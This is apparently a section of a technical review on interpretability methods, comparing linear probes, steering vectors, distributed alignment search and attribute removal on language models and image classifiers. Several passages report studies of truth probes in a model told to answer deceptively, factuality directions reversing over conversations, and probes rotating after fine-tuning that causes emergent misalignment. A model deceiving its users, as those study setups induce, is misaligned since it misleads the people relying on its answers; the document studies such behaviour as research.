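In the small transformer, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, presumably little more than rounding error, accounted for 91.5% of the squared length of the least-squares weights. Chance covariance cannot explain this result, because the data were complete. But covariance from any source becomes a large weight when divided by such a small variance.

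Testing the probe on new data does not always reveal the problem. In Llama, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed. In the small transformer, however, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though intervening along the least-squares directions had almost no effect.

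In Llama, ridge largely ignored the largest principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so ridge does not simply choose the direction with the most variance. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach the covariance with the target, which is the pattern rather than the filter. The best interventions in Llama came from an intermediate penalty, which Emneby and colleagues chose by testing about a dozen values on interventions. Ridge was therefore partly tuned on the test later used to judge it, though far less than DAS, which was trained on that test.

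The result also applies only to changes of the size the intervention makes. Exchanging a coordinate that hardly varies between people hardly changes the representation, so a small effect is expected. The experiments show that natural variation along the least-squares direction does not influence the output, but a much larger change might. Natural variation is what matters for removing a spurious feature. Deleting a direction like this from the bird classifier would make this probe fail but leave the classifier's reliance on the background almost intact.

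### Splitting a truth probe into sparse features

A direction that the network does use may combine several features, and only some of them may account for the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a direction that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively, and it answered either "True" or "False".

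They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each representation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, here of 16,384 features:

$$z\approx\sum_i f_i d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used $|\langle w,d_i\rangle|$, the alignment of a feature with the probe's direction $w$. The second used the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The two top-16 lists had only two features in common. That is far more than chance, but it means that most features aligned with the probe were not among those to which the output was most sensitive.

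They then deleted sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each feature in the set, and counted how many answers changed.

| Deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Deleting the 16 shared features changed two thirds as many answers as deleting the whole direction. Deleting the 16 most aligned features changed far fewer, even though it removed more than twice as much of the representation's length. The gradient ranking alone did no better, and deleting its top 16 features changed only 5.4% of answers. A feature can be aligned with the probe but rarely active, or have a steep gradient that does not persist over the full distance of an ablation.

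Selecting features by both their alignment with the probe and their activity worked better than using alignment alone. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on the data. Deleting these features changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction.

The advantage of the shared features was smaller on held-out statements. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and deleting an equal number of features aligned only with the probe changed 8.5%. The deletions also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the answer towards "True" whether or not "True" was correct. The study covers just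 one layer of one model.

### Steering where decoding fails

A probe can find directions the network ignores, and decoding can also fail where an intervention works. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six language models. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average representation of prompts without examples from that of prompts with 15 worked examples, then added a multiple of this difference, called a function vector, to the representation of new prompts without examples.

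To test decoding, he applied the model's final readout to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. He counted decoding as successful if, in at least one layer, the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of prompts. He counted steering as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time.

Steering and decoding both worked in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering worked in 10, and only decoding worked in 3. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the right answer 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens succeeded on at most 5.6% of prompts in any layer.

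Nadaf also trained a stronger probe, a small nonlinear network, to predict the answer from the representation, along with a control trained on shuffled labels. The nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of these 10 cases, including the capitals. Three of the other five involved the colours of objects. A few common colours cover most of those answers, so the control scored at least as well as the real probe. The test could hardly have detected decodable information in these three cases, so they are weak evidence that none exists.

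Decoding and steering concerned different things, which also makes the result less paradoxical. Decoding tested whether the answer, such as "Paris", could be read from runs without a function vector. The vector itself probably encodes an instruction to name the capital, which the remaining layers then carry out. Because the vector is a difference in means, the coordinate along it separates prompts with examples from prompts without them. Searching only for directions that encode the final answer can therefore miss others that affect the output.

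### Interventions that create unnatural representations

Adding a multiple of a vector to a representation, or exchanging coordinate values between natural representations, can produce a representation that no real input would. Suppose the natural representations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Both $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r,r)$, which lies well outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this eventually happens for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also observed representations shifting away from natural ones under difference-in-means interventions, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS.

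The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. The danger is that it produces the expected output through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x,0,x)$, and its output is

$$2h_2+h_3 .$$

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the signal passes entirely through the third. We now interchange the coordinate along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as we would expect if the network used that direction, although it never does. The intervention picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and writes it to the second, which is normally zero.

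Makelov and colleagues also report such a case in GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with one of two names mentioned earlier. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but the direction was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider the problem less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

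Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these interventions hardly worked. In layers of this type, interchange accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 normally solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues would interpret such low accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the average change in the difference between the two names' scores.

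They also object to the test for illusions, which repeats the intervention using only the part of the direction that the next layer can read. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction counts as illusory. In the copying network, the genuine direction is $(0,0,1)$, and its readable part is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Intervening along that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the genuine direction fails. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it scores higher than the genuine one. If we rescale the readable parts to length one, both directions keep their full effect, and the test can't distinguish them.

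In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) settled part of this dispute by deliberately building hidden routes. They gave four language models extra units that stayed at zero on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour did not change. They then trained DAS to change the models' choice between "he" and "she". When the hidden routes involved unusual activity in individual units, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended on those routes. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. An optimiser will thus often exploit a hidden route if one exists and is easier to use than the normal one.

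They also looked for such routes in the unmodified models by limiting later units to their natural range and measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on unusual activity in individual units. This is reassuring only about conspicuous routes. In the modified models, the check caught 80–94% of the successes that used them, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual.

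### Safeguards

One safeguard is to use only values that occur naturally, as Emneby and colleagues did by copying each coordinate from a real person's representation. This prevents extreme values but not unnatural combinations of values, since the misleading interchange in the copying network also used a natural coordinate.

Another is to check how far the changed representation lies from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its changed representations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within the natural range. However, in Liu and Chen's "he" or "she" task, representations that succeeded through a hidden route were, if anything, closer to their nearest natural neighbours than those that succeeded normally. Closeness at the layer of the intervention is therefore weak evidence that the later layers behave normally.

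Monitoring the later layers seems to work better. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in those layers. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of successes that depended on hidden routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while overall success on the "he" or "she" task fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions the model normally uses, nearly all of its remaining successes relied on hidden routes, even with the penalty.

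Grant and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the changed representation and the average of natural representations with the intended values. On artificial data, a DAS direction trained with this penalty alone also worked better on classes left out of its training. They point out that smaller shifts reduce the risk of hidden routes but do not eliminate it.

Overlapping features cause a different side effect. If two features have unit directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, moving the representation a distance $t$ along $d_i$ changes the coordinate along $d_j$ by $t\langle d_i,d_j\rangle$. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduce this effect by training a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" in an arithmetic problem with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman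 but still got the right answer. They also fine-tuned the language model around the new features, so their method produces a network that is easier to intervene on but does not provide a cleaner test of an existing one.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even an intervention that works through the normal route may not identify a unique direction. Near a given representation, adding a small vector $v$ changes the outputs by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then

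$$J(v+v_0)=Jv ,$$

and adding $v+v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour alone can't show which vector represents a concept.

In their experiments, they steered two language models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers that rated the text for the trait found little difference. In one case, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity $-0.54$) also led to similar ratings. Similar ratings could mean that the vectors are equivalent or that neither had much effect on the trait.

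The outputs themselves differed. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, the steering vector moved the next-token scores by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The experiments therefore support equivalence for the rated trait, but not for everything the model does.

It is also uncertain how many directions the networks ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated this from how representations varied across 200 prompts. But the representations of 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 independent directions, even if the network would respond to others. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect on the output.

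For our purposes, it matters that two vectors can be equivalent when added and still have different effects when deleted. Suppose the representation has two coordinates and the score is simply the first. Adding $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ raises the score by 1 either way. Deleting the direction $(1,0)$ reduces every score to zero, but deleting $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the score from $z_1$ to

$$\tfrac12(z_1-z_2).$$

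Deleting a direction means measuring the activation's coordinate along it and subtracting that component, whereas steering only adds a fixed vector. Anyone who plans to delete a direction should therefore test deletion and its effects on other outputs, rather than rely on successful steering.

### What an intervention cannot show

An intervention's result applies to the inputs tested. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) performs interchanges between all pairs of sampled inputs and links two inputs only if the interchange works in both directions. The groups of linked inputs show where an explanation holds, which a single average accuracy can hide. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes interchange tests as checking a regularity across pairs of inputs, rather than establishing what would have happened for each input.

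More importantly for distribution shift, a direction can have a strong effect and still not be worth keeping. In the sign-reversal model of the previous section, the training readout is $z_1+4z_2$. Ignoring noise, both coordinates are $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds in the training data. Giving a landbird a waterbird's value of $z_1$ raises the score by 2, while doing the same with $z_2$ raises it by 8. By this measure, the spurious direction $z_2$ is more important than $z_1$.

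After the reversal, the readout still gives $z_2$ the same weight, so changing that coordinate by a given amount has the same effect as before. Only the relation between the coordinate and the type of bird has changed. Interventions can therefore show that the bird classifier uses the background, but they can't show whether it should use it.

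## Comparisons across contexts: do the chosen directions carry over?

If the directions with the strongest effects were usually also the stable ones, researchers could choose directions by their effect in one setting and rely on them in others. Several studies of language models check whether a direction still works after changing the format of a question, the mix of the data or the preceding conversation.

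### Choosing attention heads by effect or by similarity

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new word. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, and tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

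They ranked each model's attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) in two ways:

1. By effect, using activation patching. They scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
2. By similarity. They computed the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then measured how well these values matched a table with 1 for pairs that shared a relation and 0 for all others, whatever the format.

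The chance figures below follow from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared heads in the two top 20s | Expected by chance | Shared heads in the two top 100s | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2 |

The two top-20 lists share almost no heads. In three of the four models, they still overlap more than random lists would, and the top-100 lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance. A head with a large effect is therefore somewhat more likely than average to represent relations consistently.

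Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format. To check this in the larger Llama model, Opiełka and colleagues inserted activations from one format into another. The five heads with the largest effects then included one to four of the original top five by effect, and none of the top five by similarity.

To compare the two kinds of heads as steering tools, they summed the average outputs of the top few heads of each kind for one relation in one format, then added a multiple of each sum to the representation of new prompts. I will call these sums patching vectors and similarity vectors.

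The test prompts gave three antonym pairs, then two translations from English into French, then a new word. Given "salty", the larger Llama model put 49% of its probability on the start of the French word "salé" and 2% on "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability after steering towards antonyms.

| Format that supplied the vector | Patching vector | Similarity vector |
|---|---|---|
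| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the starts of "sucré" and "doux" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The patching vector from French prompts still produced antonyms, but in French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Across all relations and models, patching vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched, while similarity vectors gave smaller gains that carried over more consistently. Similarity vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present rather than introduce one.

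Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts gave nearly perpendicular patching vectors for the same relation. A difference in direction does not always affect steering much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, seven types of prompt gave vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

The results are limited evidence about distribution shift for two reasons. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads using all three formats, so the main test did not try the selected heads on a new format. More importantly, a model can represent a property consistently even when the property's relation to the target changes. For example, a bird classifier could represent water the same way in every photograph, but water would still stop predicting waterbirds if the backgrounds changed.

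### Earlier evidence that effect and transfer go together

Earlier results on the difference in means had looked more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". When checking addition, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues then fitted probes for the right answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

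To measure effect, they reflected each representation about its average along the probe's direction $v$:

$$z\;\mapsto\;z-2\langle z-\mu,v\rangle v .$$

For example, if the average coordinate is 1, a coordinate of 4 becomes $-2$. Reflecting along the difference in means changed the models' answers far more than reflecting along the weights of a logistic or linear discriminant classifier.

The measure of transfer was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. It was rescaled so that 0 is roughly the level of Bob's answers and 1 the level of Alice's.

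| Probe | From Alice to Bob | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The difference in means generalised best from easy to hard questions when Alice was the speaker throughout. Logistic regression did better when only the speaker changed, and the two methods did equally well when both speaker and difficulty changed. The reflections also had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where the difference in means transferred best. The link between the reflections' effect and transfer is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

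Mallen and colleagues also compared several estimates of one property at one layer, whereas Opiełka and colleagues compared different components of the network and selected some of them for their effect. Classifier weights often pick up directions that cancel noise, so a cleaner estimate of a property could plausibly both change the output more and transfer better. The 2023 results don't imply that ranking many components by effect will find the stable ones.

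### A shared direction and a residual for each environment

A difference in means can also steer well and transfer terribly, as Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, found when they tested their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). For an input from environment $e$, CARE computes the score

$$\langle w_0,z\rangle+\langle r_e,z\rangle+b,\qquad \langle w_0,r_e\rangle=0,$$

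where the shared direction $w_0$ is the same in every environment, the residual $r_e$ belongs to one environment, and both have length one. Training fits all of them together to predict the concept. An optional penalty discourages the shared direction from predicting better in some environments than in others. On new data, one can use the shared direction alone, or add the residual if the environment is known.

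In one task, the concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The environments were simple subjects ("The grandfather") and subjects with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural ones had a clause, and the hardest test reversed these proportions. To measure steering, Karlekar and colleagues divided the likelihood of the original verb form by the likelihood of the opposite form after the intervention, so a ratio below 1 means that steering succeeded. These are the results for the reversed test at layer 10 of GPT-2:

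| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Likelihood ratio after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 6.0% | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 19.2% | 27.8 |
| CARE, shared direction | 84.5% | 11.2 |
| CARE, shared direction plus residual | 85.9% | 3.71 |

The difference in means was the worst probe but the only direction here that steered successfully. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose number contributes $\pm1$ to the first coordinate and sentence structure contributes $\pm3$ to the second. With the 95-to-5 skew, the difference in means is $(2,5.4)$. A plural subject without a clause is represented as $(1,-3)$, whose inner product with this vector is $-14.2$, so the probe classifies it as singular. But if the later layers determine the verb form from the first coordinate alone, adding the vector still pushes the verb towards the plural. A feature that the later layers don't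 use for the verb can therefore make a direction a bad probe without stopping it from steering.

Karlekar and colleagues compared the methods in 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data. One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate probe in 28 of them and steered best in 19, while the difference in means steered best in the other 11.

Existing methods that look for a single invariant direction received the same environment labels but reached at most 22.3% in the GPT-2 test above. Some of them penalise differences in loss between environments, but a probe that relies on sentence structure is wrong about 5% of the time in both, so there is little difference to penalise. CARE presumably does better because the residuals can absorb the shortcut, leaving the shared direction to capture number.

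For the same reason, adding the residual can reduce accuracy. In the language model Ministral-3B, accuracy on the reversed test fell from 79.4% with the shared direction alone to 6.1% with the residual added. Almost every training example in an environment had the same label, so a residual could lower its loss by predicting that label for every input from its environment.

The shared direction also carried over to new data. For harmful requests, Karlekar and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, using Gemma-2B. The shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. A direction that Arditi and colleagues had optimised for controlling refusal steered well on these prompts but was only 50.0% accurate as a probe. An accuracy of exactly 50% on balanced data may mean that the threshold was misplaced, not that the direction contained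 no information. But CARE does not always succeed. For refusal at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction was the best probe on the reversed test, but its accuracy was only 44.5%, which is worse than guessing.

These experiments come closest to the bird problem because they reverse a correlation and measure accuracy. However, they measure the accuracy of a new probe for a concept, not whether deleting the unstable part improves an existing classifier.

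### Separating meaning from wording

CARE needs environment labels. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, instead use two kinds of edits to a sentence. Starting from a question such as "What is the official language of France?", they collect paraphrases and questions with a different meaning, such as one about France's currency. For each kind of edit, they average $\Delta z\,\Delta z^\top$, where $\Delta z$ is the change in the representation. They then solve the generalised eigenvalue problem

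$$S_{\text{meaning}}\,v=\lambda\,(S_{\text{wording}}+\varepsilon I)\,v ,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is essentially the squared movement along $v$ when the meaning changes, divided by the squared movement when only the wording changes. Suppose the squared movements along two coordinates are 9 and 1 for changes of meaning, and 9 and 0.1 for paraphrases. The ratios are 1 and 10, so the method prefers the second coordinate even though it moves less. The directions with the highest ratios span the invariant part of the representation, and everything perpendicular to them is the nuisance part.

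Dasgupta and colleagues tested the split by replacing one part of a question's representation with the same part from another question. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The ranges cover nine language models.

| Part replaced | Replacement from a paraphrase | Replacement from a related question with a different meaning |
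|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |
| Nuisance | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |

As intended, replacing the invariant part changes the output much more when the replacement comes from an input with a different meaning than when it comes from a paraphrase. The small effect of paraphrases is weaker evidence, because the method chose this part because it changes little under paraphrase, although the test did use new paraphrases. Replacing the nuisance part with a paraphrase's nuisance part changes the output about three times as much as replacing the invariant part does. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably retains some meaning, so deleting it could do damage.

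The method also computes a separate split for each starting question, using ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning. Ten changes can span at most ten directions, so when the invariant part has 32 dimensions, at least 22 of them have a ratio of zero. Separate splits may be adequate for studying the neighbourhood of one question, but they do not provide a single projection for a classifier to apply to new inputs.

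### Truth directions that flip with negation

A truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, can work perfectly in one context and backwards in another. Following *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), let $t_A$ be the mean representation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The sum $t_A+t_N$ gives a general truth direction, and the difference $t_A-t_N$ gives one that reverses for negated statements.

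Suppose a statement's representation is

$$z=\tau\,(g+p\,q),$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated, and the vectors $g$ and $q$ are perpendicular. Then $t_A=2(g+q)$ and $t_N=2(g-q)$, so the general direction is $g$ and the flipping direction is $q$. Applied to a negated statement, a probe along $t_A$ gives

$$\langle t_A,\;\tau(g-q)\rangle=2\tau\,\big(\|g\|^2-\|q\|^2\big).$$

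On negated statements, the probe works if $g$ is longer than $q$, is uninformative if they are equally long, and is always wrong if $q$ is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements but ranked negated ones in nearly the reverse order. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12. The general direction became dominant in the middle layers, where the probes began to work on negated statements. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues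 argue that this describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have revealed that the probe at layer 7 was unstable.

Results are more mixed for other changes of context. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every case, so a general direction existed, although training on one type had not found it.

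They could predict how well a probe would transfer from the quantity

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the old probe and of one trained on the new data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new data. This is just the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity, but computing it requires labels from the new context.

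The general direction transferred best as a probe but, as in other cases, was not the best for steering. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the representations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one on factual questions. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test favoured directions from similar factual data. A direction specific to agreeing with users lowered the ratio even more than the general one. They also obtained the directions from probe weights by repeated projection, which can select directions that the model barely uses.

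### When the context changes the direction

A conversation can reverse the meaning of a direction without changing the model's weights. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to fit a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. When they added opposite-day prompts to the data used to fit the direction, the new direction worked with or without the instruction.

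This second direction failed in other conversations. In one, the model discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers to questions on that topic scored as more factual than true ones, while true answers to general science questions still mostly scored higher than false ones. A check on general questions would have missed the failure. Replaying the conversation had this effect even if another model had written it. Steering along a fixed direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. One explanation is that the direction tracks what the model's current role would assert, which is usually true.

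In these experiments, the direction stayed fixed and the statements moved along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) instead recomputed the direction with and without a relevant passage and measured the angle between the two. In four language models, the directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. However, the angles had no consistent relation to changes in the probabilities of the model's answers, so a large angle does not necessarily mean a large change in behaviour.

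Further training can also rotate a direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares truth probes before and after fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. The cosine similarities between the earlier and later probes were 0.35, 0.49 and 0.58 in three models. Fine-tuning a model to adopt a persona caused no comparable rotation.

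Rotations of this size would matter for deletion. If the difference in means between two groups rotates so that its cosine similarity with the old direction is $c$, projecting out the old direction leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of its squared length. Similarities of 0.58 and 0.35 leave 66% and 88%. Deleting a background direction from a classifier and then fine-tuning it could therefore leave most of the background information in place. The resulting loss of accuracy would depend on how much weight the classifier gives to what remains, which none of these studies measured.

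## Benchmark experiments: removing a labelled attribute from a frozen representation

Researchers have tested deletion directly on image and text classifiers, usually with the same design:

1. Train a network in the usual way on data where the spurious attribute is correlated with the target, then freeze it.
2. Use labels for the attribute to estimate its directions in the last-layer representation, and delete them.
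3. Fit a new linear classifier for the target to the edited representations.
4. Measure its accuracy, especially its worst-group accuracy, on test data where attribute and target are independent.

Removing a labelled attribute can only work if the frozen representation already contains the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by training a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey images. The first network had thus learned to recognise birds almost as well as the second, but its readout still relied on the background.

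Both networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in small networks without this pretraining. One exception was a network trained on images of a handwritten digit above a car or truck, where the digit always matched the vehicle. Even a classifier fitted to balanced data could not reliably recover the vehicle from this network's features, so no edit to the last layer could fix it.

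### Why a probe for the background also uses the bird

When bird and background are correlated, a probe for the background can often gain accuracy by also using the bird. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe may use the bird even when the background coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same boundary with enough training.

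Suppose the representation has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background:

| Image | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (common) | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land (common) | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land (rare) | 1 | −2 |
| Landbird on water (rare) | −1 | 2 |

The sign of the second coordinate always gives the background, and a probe that uses only this coordinate has a margin of 1. But a probe with weights proportional to $(1,2)$ has a margin of 1.34. The common images are closest to the first probe's boundary, and in those images the bird also indicates the background, so giving the bird coordinate some weight moves them further from the boundary.

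Projecting out $(1,2)$ changes the bird coordinate from $b$ to $0.8b-0.4g$, where $g$ is the background coordinate. A classifier that used only the bird coordinate before the projection now also depends on the background. It gives a waterbird with $g=1$ a score of 0.4, but misclassifies one with $g=3$, which scores $-0.4$. The remaining dimension still predicts the background correctly in the common images, so a second round of INLP (iterative nullspace projection) deletes it too, leaving nothing.

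To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Removing the attribute should therefore have changed nothing. They then ran INLP on data where the attribute and target were correlated, without refitting the classifier. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60%.

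Stopping early can also leave the classifier more sensitive to the attribute than it was before the removal. In an artificial text task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, changing the attribute in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. It would also be wrong to take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the original classifier had used the attribute.

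Because the classifier stayed fixed, these results reflect both lost information and a mismatch between the old classifier and the new representation. Refitting the classifier can fix the mismatch but can't recover the information INLP removed.

The usual criterion for success, that a probe predicts the background no better than chance, is part of the problem. In skewed data the bird itself predicts the background, so a method that keeps deleting information until it meets this criterion has to damage the information about the bird.

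### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege and colleagues designed joint subspace estimation (JSE) in 2024 to avoid this damage by estimating the target's directions along with the attribute's. For birds and backgrounds, it works as follows:

1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one for the bird and one for the background, with perpendicular weight vectors.
2. If the bird vector passes a statistical test, project it out temporarily and return to step 1. Continue until no bird vector passes.
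3. Test the current background vector, which is now perpendicular to all the bird directions found. If it passes, add it to the list of background directions, delete everything on that list from the original representations, and return to step 1 with the bird directions restored. If it fails, stop.
4. Fit a new classifier for the bird to the representations without the background directions.

A background vector passes the test if its coordinate predicts the background better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the bird. INLP uses only the first condition. The test for bird vectors is the same, with bird and background swapped.

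Each comparison uses the difference $d$ between two cross-entropy losses on a validation set. Let $\bar d_g$, $s_g^2$ and $n_g$ be the mean, variance and number of these differences in group $g$. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\tfrac14\sum_g \bar d_g}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{16}\sum_g s_g^2/n_g}},$$

and a background vector passes if $t$ is below $-1.645$ in both comparisons, which corresponds to a 5% significance level.

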